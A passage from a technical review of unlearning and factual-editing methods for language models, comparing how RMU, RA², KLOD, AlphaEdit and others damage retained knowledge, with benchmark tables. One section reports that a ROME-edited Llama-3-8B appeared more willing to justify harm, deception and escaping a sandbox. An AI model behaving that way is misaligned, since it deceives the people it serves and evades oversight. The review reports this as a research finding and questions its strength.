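The unedited model scores higher with the altered option than on ordinary MMLU, probably because an out-of-place answer is easy to rule out. Measured against that higher baseline, RMU loses 8.5 points, about twice the gap between its own scores on the altered test and ordinary MMLU.

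A developer might not mind if a model breaks down after a real question about bioweapons, but much milder contexts have the same effect. Ling and colleagues asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green. It named chlorophyll when given the question alone, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a note saying that the prompt came from a biosecurity review and needed no operational instructions. Peleg and colleagues found that a single word can be enough. They used RMU to train a model to forget the Challenger disaster, with a narrow set of retained questions. RMU's effect then appeared at every capitalized "Challenger", even in a question about the word's spelling, but not at the lowercase form.

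Ling and colleagues attribute the damage to where the edit moves the model's activations. RMU moves activations for text the model is meant to forget into a region that the later layers never learned to use. A harmless question also fails if something in its prompt triggers the same shift.

RA² instead moves these activations toward ones the model already produces for ordinary text. Ling and colleagues run retained Wikipedia text through Zephyr and choose 5,000 widely spaced activations from its seventh layer as anchors. For each token of forget text, they find the three anchors closest in direction to its activation and train the model to turn the activation toward them. A second loss term keeps the eighth layer's activations for retained text close to their original values.

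They tested this explanation by reversing the direction, so that training pushed the activations away from the anchors. This barely changed accuracy on WMDP (from 30.6% to 29.3%) or MMLU (from 56.8% to 57.2%), but it lowered accuracy after a hazardous example from 44.6% to 25.9%. The direction of the shift therefore matters, though the usual two scores don't measure its effect. RA² still does considerable damage, lowering accuracy after a hazardous example from 73.0% to 50.6% on Qwen3-8B.

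### Comparing edits that forget equally much

An edit that removes little knowledge usually does little damage, so damage is comparable only between edits that remove similar amounts. In RippleBench, TAR and gradient difference suppressed the target most and also did the most damage to distant topics. Their poor results may therefore partly reflect how strongly the developers applied these methods.

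By contrast, one method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) preserved at least 99.6% accuracy on harmless questions that closely matched hazardous ones, but it lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%, about an eighth of the way to random guessing.

Small differences in forgetting can matter too. In Ling and colleagues' table, RA² beats RMU by almost 13 points after a hazardous example, but it forgets less, with WMDP accuracy about 2 points higher. When they strengthened RA² by a third in a single run, WMDP accuracy fell to 28.1% and accuracy after a hazardous example fell to 32.6%, only 3 points above RMU. A version with 2,000 anchors did better, scoring 28.6% on WMDP and 39.4% after a hazardous example. RA² probably has an advantage over RMU at equal forgetting, but its size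 is uncertain. The comparison with RMU-LAT is more reliable, since the two forget almost equally and RA² leads by 18 points.

In another of Ling and colleagues' experiments, NPO scored 45.3% after a hazardous example, with WMDP accuracy at 29.9%. That score is slightly better than RA²'s, although NPO's MMLU accuracy was about 2 points lower. Adding the anchors to NPO raised the score after a hazardous example to 49.1% and MMLU accuracy to 57.3% without weakening the forgetting.

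Comparing edits at equal levels of forgetting requires a reliable measure of forgetting, and Peleg and colleagues show that a test can easily overstate it. A model may stop answering the questions used in training but still reveal the facts when someone asks differently, which they call under-forgetting. Over-forgetting is the opposite failure, in which the model loses facts outside the target. The two need different tests because a developer can list the facts to forget and ask about each one in many ways, but can only sample from everything the model should retain.

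For each of their four topics, Peleg and colleagues chose 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the number of seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers only to the disaster of January 1986, so the model has to work out which event it means. With rephrasings, there are 45 questions per fact. The standard for forgetting is strict, because a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it, even by luck.

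Researchers first trained models to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions. After RMU, Llama-3.2-3B still gave 4% of the facts when asked directly, 80% when asked indirectly and 100% when asked reverse questions. After NPO, the shares were 16%, 28% and 96%. Testing with direct questions alone would have made both edits look largely successful.

Peleg and colleagues then trained on both direct and reverse questions, with a more varied retain set, and tried several step sizes for each method. The table shows the smallest and largest step sizes. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal while keeping its predictions on retained questions close to the original model's.

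| Edit | Facts still revealed | Retained questions answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51.1% | 58.0% |
| RMU, smallest steps | 96% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| RMU, largest steps | 76% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| NPO, smallest steps | 44% | 34.6% | 56.2% |
| NPO, largest steps | 4% | 29.4% | 54.0% |
| Gradient difference, smallest steps | 40% | 45.8% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference, largest steps | 0% | 39.7% | 55.7% |
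| JensUn++, smallest steps | 96% | 51.1% | 57.9% |
| JensUn++, largest steps | 0% | 48.2% | 57.0% |

With the smallest steps, RMU looks nearly harmless but leaves almost all the facts recoverable. With the largest steps, it ruins the model and still leaves three-quarters of the facts recoverable. RMU's original tests used broad subjects, with long documents as the forget set, so short questions about 25 facts may suit it badly. Among edits that removed every fact, JensUn++ preserved 8.5 points more of the knowledge meant to be kept than gradient difference did, while their MMLU scores differed by only 1.3 points.

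Knowledge closest to the unlearned topics remains the hardest to protect. After unlearning all four topics with JensUn++, Llama revealed 3% of the targeted facts, and its accuracy on the closest tier had fallen from 44.0% to 38.7%. The four rival methods reduced accuracy on that tier to between 17.3% and 30.7% and removed less of the targeted knowledge. On Ministral, JensUn++ lowered accuracy on the closest tier from 38.7% to 29.3%. This tier has only about 25 test questions per topic, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

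## Correcting facts: which changes should spread and which should not

An unlearning edit should ideally change nothing outside its target. Correcting a fact is harder because some related answers have to change too. If a developer corrects who a person's mother is, the model should also name the new mother's other children as the person's siblings, or it will contradict itself. It should still give the same birthplace, because changing unrelated facts would create new errors.

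### Testing what follows from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this double requirement, described in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They used the public database Wikidata to generate several thousand edits, some real and some invented, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The questions fall under six criteria, illustrated here with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

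| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Yes, to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes, to include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
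| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | No, still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods to language models with up to 20 billion weights. They scored only edits that had worked and only questions the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%, even though edited models got nearly all the aliasing questions right. After edits about well-known subjects with MEMIT, one of the three methods, which can insert many facts at once, GPT-2 XL scored 6.7% on logical generalization and 24.3% on relation specificity. It therefore answered wrongly about three-quarters of the questions about facts that should have stayed the same.

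Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked much better. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this beat ROME, which edits one fact at a time, by 29 points on average. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 43.8% on RippleEdits, compared with 14.5% for ROME and 16.8% for AlphaEdit, which restricts its weight changes to protect other knowledge.

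Newer editors seem to have improved more at preserving facts than at spreading changes. In *SUIT* (2025), which tests 100 edits about well-known subjects, AlphaEdit scored 59.7% on relation specificity and MEMIT scored 22.0%. Their scores on logical generalization were close, at 21.0% and 18.8%. These comparisons are rough because the benchmark's standard scoring drops failed edits, so each method is scored on a different set of questions. In a similar test of 100 edits in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 edits counted toward a score, depending on the condition.

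In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found another problem with the scores. For 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can succeed by copying. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each new fact, it mostly learned to repeat the new sentence. On questions whose answers should change, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% when the answer appeared in the edit, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% when it didn't. On questions whose answers should stay the same and weren't in the edit, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 16.0%.

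The paper's own method trains a second network to adjust the gradient computed from a new fact so that the edited model can also answer questions about the fact's consequences. This raised accuracy on the answers that can't be copied to 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt. Both scores are low partly because the small model often lacks the other facts it would need. The method also depends heavily on its training examples. On a second dataset, accuracy was 64.0% for relations and entities seen in training and 17.7% in the hardest test with unseen ones.

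### Wanted and unwanted ripples together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured how often the same edits changed facts that should change and damaged facts that should not. Across five editing methods on the model GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so (the positive ripple rate). Of the facts that should have stayed the same, the model got an average of 64.7% wrong only after the edit (the negative ripple rate).

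An editor can make more of the wanted changes without doing more damage. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had the highest positive rate (68.2%) and the lowest negative rate (54.5%). AlphaEdit had a similar positive rate (66.8%) but a much higher negative rate (71.2%). Huang and colleagues also found more damage where the facts to be preserved lie close together in the model's internal representations, but no matching increase in wanted changes. This is only a correlation, but it suggests which facts to check first. Baser and colleagues have mapped this entanglement among 11,427 facts, partly to help developers choose which ones to protect.

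Huang and colleagues' editor plans changes to a fact and to its consequences together. It penalizes a change more heavily when the fact's representation is close to that of something the model should keep, and it rejects edits it can't plan. After 839 edit requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 55.7%.

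Those scores are far above the 2023 ones, but the task was easier. Huang and colleagues generated a list of related facts for each request and had every editor in the comparison edit those facts too. A developer who wants similar results has to work out many of the consequences of an edit in advance. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to do this and describes logical generalization as the most challenging category.

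### How an edit can pass the usual tests and still do harm

Most papers on factual editing report three scores. Reliability is accuracy on the edited question, and generalization is accuracy on rephrasings of it. Locality is the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that the edit leaves unchanged.

Suppose a developer edits a model to change a person's mother from Ana to Eva. The edited model answers "Eva" to the original question and its paraphrases, and its top predictions on a set of unrelated prompts are unchanged, so it scores 100% on all three measures. Yet it may still list Ana's children as the person's siblings, or it may now get the person's birthplace wrong. The three measures don't cover either question.

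Locality can also miss damage on the prompts it does cover, because it usually compares only the most likely token. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 90% to 40% and the next most likely token has 35%, the prediction counts as unchanged. But chatbots often pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A user would then see something other than "Paris" 60% of the time, up from 10%.

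### How small shifts in probability accumulate

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning allows this kind of drift because its loss depends only on the probability of the new answer. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of about 67% and 33%, and an edit raises the new answer from almost nothing to 85%. The two words could split the remaining 15% as 10% and 5%, keeping their two-to-one ratio, or as 1% and 14%. The loss is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence between the two words' old and new relative shares is 0 in the first and about 1.2 in the second. Because all prompts share the same weights, thousands of such shifts can change answers elsewhere.

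KLOD is a fine-tuning method that limits these shifts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{odds}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{nt}} + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

The odds term raises the probability of each token of the new answer until it reaches 85%, then stops. The non-target term is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, leaving out the new answer's token because its probability is supposed to change. The other probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The prefix term is the ordinary KL divergence at the earlier positions in the edit sentence, where nothing should change.

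Jeong and colleagues applied 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General ability is the average score on five tests covering arithmetic, exam questions, trivia, sentiment and translation.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
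| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning (LocFT-BF) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

Fine-tuning with the usual loss made nearly every edit succeed but changed 98% of the predictions on unrelated prompts. On the edited prompts, the KL divergence among non-target words was 8.97 with this method and 0.15 with KLOD. Removing the non-target term from KLOD lowered locality to 9.2%, and also removing the prefix term lowered it to 2.0%. Stopping at 85% therefore does little by itself. Most of the benefit on CounterFact comes from preserving the other words' relative probabilities.

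On CounterFact, a noticeable part of the damage, though less than half, comes from new answers appearing in the wrong places. In the version with neither KL term, about a fifth of the changed predictions switched to a word from the edited answer. The rest switched to something else, as expected if the edits disturb the whole distribution.

KLOD's protection weakens generalization to rephrased questions, where it scored 8 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 85% to almost 100% brought generalization up to 62.4% but cut locality to 19.5%. Even at the 85% threshold, more than half of the unrelated predictions changed. The results were better on ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, where locality was 86.5% with KLOD and 51.2% with fine-tuning.

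Damage grows with the number of edits, though not in proportion. When Jeong and colleagues applied KLOD to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, locality on CounterFact was 44.9% after 500 edits, 34.1% after 1,000 and 29.5% after 3,000, so the first 500 edits caused most of the damage. On Llama with ZsRE, locality after 150,000 edits was still around 60% with KLOD and roughly 30% with fine-tuning. Both methods train on all the edits together in shuffled batches, so a developer who must apply corrections one at a time may get different results.

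### General ability after many edits

In 2024, Gu and colleagues reported that factual editing can harm reasoning, question answering and the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jeong and colleagues show that this remains a problem for some methods but not all. In their tests, 3,000 CounterFact edits lowered Llama's general ability score from 62.1 to 25.5 with AlphaEdit, but only to 60.8 with KLOD. UltraEdit preserved the score equally well, but little more than a third of its edits worked.

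General ability can collapse while the edits still look successful. On Qwen, 500 AlphaEdit edits reduced the general ability score from 54.8 to 19.7, although reliability was 82%. After 3,000 edits, reliability had also fallen to zero. AlphaEdit's performance probably depends on the setup, since Jeong and colleagues used a public library's default settings. Huang and colleagues report that 97.8% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded after 2,000 CounterFact requests on Llama 3, but they also gave the editor related facts and may have scored success differently.

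Edits can also do the reverse, leaving general ability intact but badly damaging unrelated facts. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's general ability score was still 62.1, but almost half of its predictions on unrelated prompts had changed.

### An automated search for side effects

All these tests check only for damage that someone anticipated. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead used language models to search for differences between a model and its edited version. They used ROME to make ten edits to Llama-3-8B, including one that changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania.

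The edits did fairly well on the usual measures, raising accuracy from 36% to 98% on both the edited questions and their rephrasings, with locality at 80%. But accuracy on questions one step removed from the edits rose only from 57% to 59%.

Both models then responded to prompts about values and personality, prompts about common misconceptions, and the openings of Wikipedia sentences. For each group of related prompts, GPT-5 read 20 responses from each model and described how they differed. A judge, Qwen3-Next, used the description to guess which model had written each of a set of new responses. Pope and colleagues kept a description only if the judge did better than chance after they corrected for the number of descriptions tested. On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed for the values prompts, 37 of 50 for the Wikipedia prompts, and 13 of 15 for the misconceptions prompts.

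The edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt. It portrayed entertainers as exiles, political prisoners and human-rights campaigners. It was also more likely to endorse dominance and to justify harm or deception. But a standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for statements about values showed almost no change, with an average shift of 1.5 percentage points across 135 traits.

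The evidence for topic drift is strong for this model. The judge saw one response from each version, along with a description saying that the edited model recasts entertainers as political figures, and picked out the edited model's response about 88% of the time. The subject matter also fits the edits, some of which gave Tirana or Tajikistan as a place of death.

The ethical drift is much less certain. For prompts about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for testing an AI) and about deceiving people for a good cause, the corresponding figure was about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each description also combines several differences, so the judge may have partly recognized the edited model by its tendency to turn prompts into questionnaires. When Pope and colleagues cut these two descriptions down to their main claims, the figures were 56% and 59%. GPT-5 grouped the descriptions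 into broader themes such as ethical drift, but Pope and colleagues did not test the themes statistically.

The procedure produced no validated descriptions on the values prompts for a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, so it doesn't find differences everywhere. But two other judge models validated only about half as many descriptions of the ROME-edited model, so the results depend on the choice of judge. The findings about factual editing also all come from one set of ten edits made with one method. Without a comparison set of edits on other subjects, it is impossible to tell whether any ethical drift comes from ROME, from these particular facts or from factual editing in general.

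## How much retained data is needed, and which data

Developers rarely have a model's full training data when they edit it, and replaying all of it would take about as much compute as retraining. They therefore need to know how small a sample is enough and which data it should include. The most systematic measurements of sample size come from research on continual learning.

### The 1% rule

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) trained five language models, ranging from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers, computer code and mathematics problems, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. During fine-tuning, they drew 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the examples from the original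 web text. These combinations came to 1,500 runs.

For each run, they took the model at the point where its loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, then measured its loss on web text. One formula fits the results well:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_0$ and $L$ are the losses on web text before and after fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens of new text, and $N$ is the number of parameters. $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with $D$ because a model trains for longer on a larger collection and drifts further from where it started. Forgetting shrinks as $N$ grows, and replay reduces it in the same way. For arXiv papers $B$ is 544, so making web text 1% of the training mix reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4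 times larger.

Replay divides the middle term, which is the part of the damage that depends on the new text, by $(1+Bp)^{\alpha}$. The fitted constants give these reductions:

| Share of replayed text | Wikipedia ($B=287$, $\alpha=0.53$) | arXiv ($B=544$, $\alpha=0.74$) | Mathematics ($B=9135$, $\alpha=0.74$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 1% | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 28-fold |
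| 5% | 4.3-fold | 12-fold | 93-fold |

Replay helps most where fine-tuning would otherwise raise the loss on web text most. When the smallest model is fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of mathematics problems, the data least like web text, the formula predicts that this loss rises by about 1.8 without replay and 0.12 with 1% replay. For Wikipedia, which resembles web text, the increases are about 0.17 and 0.11. In both cases, roughly half of the increase that remains with replay is the constant $E$, about 0.05, which replay does not reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute this constant to the step size used in fine-tuning, which is larger than the one at the end of the original training and undoes some of that training's final gains.

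Loss on the new kind of text barely depended on $p$, and a little replay sometimes improved it when new text was scarce. The protection also requires little old text. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its best point after seeing about 600,000 tokens of web text.

Longer training requires more of those tokens to be distinct. Bethune and colleagues limited the smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million distinct web tokens while it learned arXiv papers with 1% replay. Very few were enough when there was little new text, because training ended early. With a lot of new text, the model saw the same web tokens so often that it began to memorize them, and its loss on other web text rose.

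The formula is less informative about large models than its fit suggests. Its average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, or about 0.015 if the loss is 3. For the largest model, which has 1.27 billion parameters, and 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, the predicted forgetting is only about 0.05 without replay and 0.012 with 1% replay. The error is about as large as the forgetting that remains after replay, and the models developers edit today are usually much larger.

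### Why the rule doesn't protect a narrow topic

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting only as average loss on web text, and a random sample of web text contains very little about any one subject. If one token in 10,000 concerns virology, the 600,000 replayed tokens include about 60 about it, or two or three sentences. Even a large rise in the loss on virology would barely change the average. A model can therefore satisfy the 1% rule and still lose most of its knowledge of a neighboring topic.

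The rule also describes adding knowledge, which disrupts a model less than removing it. Mixing in a share $p$ of old text amounts to minimizing $(1-p)L_{\text{new}}+pL_{\text{old}}$, so when $p$ is 1%, the old text gets about a hundredth of the weight of the new. Gradient difference usually weights its forget and retain losses equally. The retained text needs that much weight because gradient ascent, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, doesn't slow down as it succeeds, and it directly degrades knowledge that neighboring topics share. The 1% figure is a reasonable starting point for a large batch of factual corrections, with separate tests for nearby facts, but it isn't evidence that 1% is enough for unlearning.

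### Few distinct examples can protect general ability

Ling and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much retained data unlearning needs. Their method, RA², penalizes changes in the model's activations on retained Wikipedia passages. They cut the set from 500 passages to 25 but kept the total number of presentations the same, so the model saw each remaining passage 20 times as often. The scores below are for Zephyr-7B.

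| Distinct retained passages | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous example | MMLU after a harmful cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6% | 41.8% | 56.3% |
| 250 | 52.9% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| 50 | 54.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 48.4% |

With only 25 passages, a twentieth of the full set, accuracy on MMLU was almost the same. The penalty itself was necessary, since MMLU accuracy fell to 26.8% when Ling and colleagues removed it. A plausible reason 25 passages are enough is that the penalty applies to every token, and a passage can be up to 2,000 tokens long. Together, the passages can contain tens of thousands of tokens of ordinary English, which is probably plenty to preserve grammar and common vocabulary.

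The experiment tested only one subset of each size, so it can't show whether the number of passages matters more than which passages are used. The particular passages may matter more, because the lowest MMLU score came from 250 passages rather than 25. That dip of nearly 4 points is far larger than the variation between repeated runs of the standard setup, which had a standard deviation of 0.06 points.

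Ling and colleagues also don't report how much hazardous knowledge the model lost with each subset. Accuracy after a hazardous example rose by 10 points when they cut the set to 25, which could reflect either an improvement or a weaker edit. In another experiment, they stopped updating the reference activations during training. Accuracy after a hazardous example rose from 43.0% to 49.5%, but accuracy on WMDP's biology questions also rose, from 29.3% to 41.2%, so the model had forgotten less of the hazardous knowledge.

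The last column instead shows a drop of 8 points. All five of its scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test may have had only 64 questions, which would make the drop five questions. The result supports the narrow conclusion that general ability needs little variety in the retained text when the edit changes only a few layers and constrains activations token by token.

### Retained examples mainly protect their own kind

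Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) found something different in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, where they varied both the number and the kind of retained examples. They worked with TOFU's fictional authors and tested whether the model kept facts about other fictional authors, which are close to the target, and facts about the real world.

With only 40 retained examples, gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods seriously damaged the model's knowledge of both fictional authors and the real world. Retaining more examples helped with all four methods, but it mainly protected other knowledge of the same kind as the examples.

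This doesn't contradict the result with 25 passages. Ling and colleagues retained general text and tested general ability, so their test matched their retained data. The units also differ, since 40 short question-and-answer pairs probably contain only a few thousand tokens. Gradient ascent also disturbs a model far more than changing the activations of a few layers does.

Tan and colleagues' main comparison shows how much retained data weakens the edit. They made the model forget five fictional authors, using 100 examples to forget and 100 to retain. Before the edit, accuracy was 70% on the other fictional authors and about 83% on real-world knowledge. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's answers still match the text it should have forgotten. The IHL method lowers the probability of a target word and raises that of the most likely alternative.

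| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Other fictional authors | Real-world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 23% | 32% |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.15 | 68% | 67% |
| NPO | 0.14 | 26% | 25% |
| NPO with retained data | 0.16 | 35% | 55% |
| IHL | 0.25 | 33% | 52% |
| IHL with retained data | 0.52 | 73% | 78% |
| Attention shifting | 0.16 | 76% | 80% |

The benefit of the same retain set can depend on the unlearning method. With gradient ascent, adding 100 retained examples restored nearly all the accuracy on neighboring authors and reduced forgetting modestly. With IHL, they restored even more accuracy, but the overlap with the forgotten answers doubled, which means that much of the apparent protection came from undoing the edit.

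Attention shifting, Tan and colleagues' own method, trains small add-on modules that reduce the attention a model pays to fact-bearing words in the forget set and increase its attention to important words in the retained text. In their tests, it protected both kinds of knowledge well whichever kind they retained, so the dependence on matching data isn't universal. It did less well on a second benchmark of raw web text, where fact-bearing words are harder to identify.

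### Which neighbors to retain

If retained examples protect their own kind, a developer with room for a few hundred should choose the kinds most at risk. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested three ideas of what makes a question a neighbor. If the model has to forget J. K. Rowling, these are:

- questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain,
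- questions about people connected to Rowling, such as the actress Emma Watson, and
- questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a neighbor of "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

To find the third kind, they replaced names and dates with placeholders and counted the single-character changes needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is 1 minus that count divided by the length of the longer question, so the two birth-date questions score 1.

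They then made Llama-3-8B forget ten famous people, using four methods tuned to similar levels of forgetting. Both here and on TOFU, performance fell most on the questions with matching structure. It fell about equally on the other two kinds, and it fell more on questions that matched in structure and also concerned a related person or profession than on any single kind. Among questions with the same structure, performance usually fell more on those about companies and products than on those about people, although the forget set contained only people.

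These questions may share more than structure. Two questions of the form "When was X born?" also ask for the same type of fact, and a model may use the same weights to retrieve any birth date. Chang and Lee found that the extra damage persisted when they rephrased the test questions. This is easier to explain if the edit harms the retrieval of birth dates in general than if it harms only the model's response to one wording.

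Chang and Lee trained with each of the three kinds of neighbor in turn and tested on all three. Retaining questions with matching structure protected those questions better than the other two retain sets did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the model trained on the correct answers and 7.35 points when it only had to keep its predictions close to the original model's. It also protected the other two kinds about as well as their own retain sets did, and sometimes better. These examples are easy to produce, because a developer can fill the same templates with new names. The method is harder to apply to hazardous biology, where the forget set consists of research papers and has no templates.

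A more general approach is to let the model's own representations decide. Xu and colleagues rank all retained examples by their distance from the forget set and draw the nearest ones more often. An example's sampling weight is

$$w = 1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of retained examples, $\alpha$ is the fraction that gets extra weight and $\beta$ sets how much. (These are different constants from those in the forgetting formula.) If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 2, the nearest example appears almost three times as often as a distant one, an example at the 5% mark twice as often, and everything beyond the nearest tenth at the normal rate. The ranking takes one pass through the retained data. It also stays valid during the edit, since distances changed by only 1.1% on average.

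The weighting improved retention by about 9% and barely changed forgetting. The share of material meant to be forgotten that the model still produced went from 24.0 to 23.7 with one learning algorithm and from 22.1 to 22.6 with the other. But with the second algorithm, the weighting only made up for damage that another part of the method had caused. Retention was 71.9 with the older method that Xu and colleagues built on, fell to 65.3 as they strengthened the forgetting, and rose to 71.1 with the weighting. MMLU stayed near 63% throughout, so it would not have revealed these changes.

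Retained examples can also be too close to the target. Tan and colleagues warn that when deletion requests arrive one after another, retained text that resembles previously deleted material can partly restore it. A developer who retains such text should therefore retest earlier deletions after each new one.

### Pruning the forget set

A developer can also reduce damage by changing which examples the model is trained to forget. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) reports that forget sets with examples widely scattered in the model's representations cause more damage than compact ones. A likely reason is that each outlier pushes the weights in its own direction and so affects nearby knowledge that the rest of the set would not.

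To fix this, they drop the outliers. They record the model's activation at the end of each forget question and run an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that become isolated after few splits. They remove the most isolated 10% of the questions and apply an ordinary unlearning method to the rest, using the usual retain set.

The table shows results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six topics of short factual questions. The first three columns measure overlap with the correct answers. The last column combines the model's probabilities for correct answers across several sets of questions.

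| Forget set | Forgotten topic | Neighboring questions | Real-world facts | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| All examples | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| 10% removed at random | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| 10% outliers removed | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

General usefulness nearly doubled compared with using the full set, and the random control shows that the choice of examples matters more than the smaller size of the set. But the score on neighboring questions, which test the knowledge most at risk, fell by 0.63 with pruning and 0.68 without it, so pruning prevented only about 7% of that damage. Removing more than 10% of the set didn't further improve the balance between forgetting and damage.

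The model mostly forgot the pruned examples anyway. Overlap with their answers fell from 1 to 0.05 with gradient ascent, 0.13 with training on refusals and 0.23 with NPO. Forgetting spread to these examples in the same way that it damages neighboring knowledge, but here the spread is useful. It is less dependable for hazardous knowledge, where an outlier may be the one dangerous procedure in a set of routine ones, so a developer should test the pruned items separately.

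An April 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues reports a related result called the coreset effect. On the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks, a random 5% of the forget set can produce about as much forgetting as the whole set. This result concerns only how many examples are needed to specify what the model should lose. A developer who cuts the forget set to 5% has no reason to cut the retain set in proportion, since the edit still affects the rest of the topic as much as before.

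### Unlearning without a retain set

Sometimes a developer has no suitable retained data. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHRED* that the forget set already contains some. In a sentence such as "She was born in Karachi on June 9, 1951", the model needs to unlearn only the few words that carry the private facts, and many of the others would appear in any English text.

SHRED uses probability to separate the tokens to forget from the rest. It runs the original model on each forget example, records the probability assigned to every token, and marks the least predictable half for forgetting. These are usually names, dates and technical terms. SHRED ignores the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because they lack preceding context.

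It then builds a target for every position. At an unmarked position, the target is the original model's prediction. At a marked one, SHRED sets the probability of the memorized token to zero and rescales the rest. If the memorized token is "June" and the original model gave "June" 60%, "July" 30% and "May" 10%, the new target is 75% for "July" and 25% for "May". A stronger variant also removes the other likely candidates, to stop the model from expressing the same fact in different words. SHRED then trains the model to match these targets, using KL divergence as the loss.

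Hu and colleagues varied the share of marked tokens to test whether the unmarked ones serve as a retain set. Marking 50% to 75% of the tokens gave a better balance between forgetting and usefulness than marking all of them, so leaving the ordinary words unmarked helps.

The table below compares SHRED with a retrained model on three benchmarks. Hubble uses models trained from scratch with known facts inserted. Each cell gives the score before unlearning, the score after SHRED, and the retrained model's score.

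| Benchmark | Forgotten material (lower is better) | Knowledge to keep | What the second score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 0.58, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.55, 0.39, 0.55 | Facts from retained news |
| MUSE, books | 0.59, 0.24, 0.29 | 0.67, 0.52, 0.75 | Facts from retained books |
| Hubble, facts about people | 1.00, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | MMLU |

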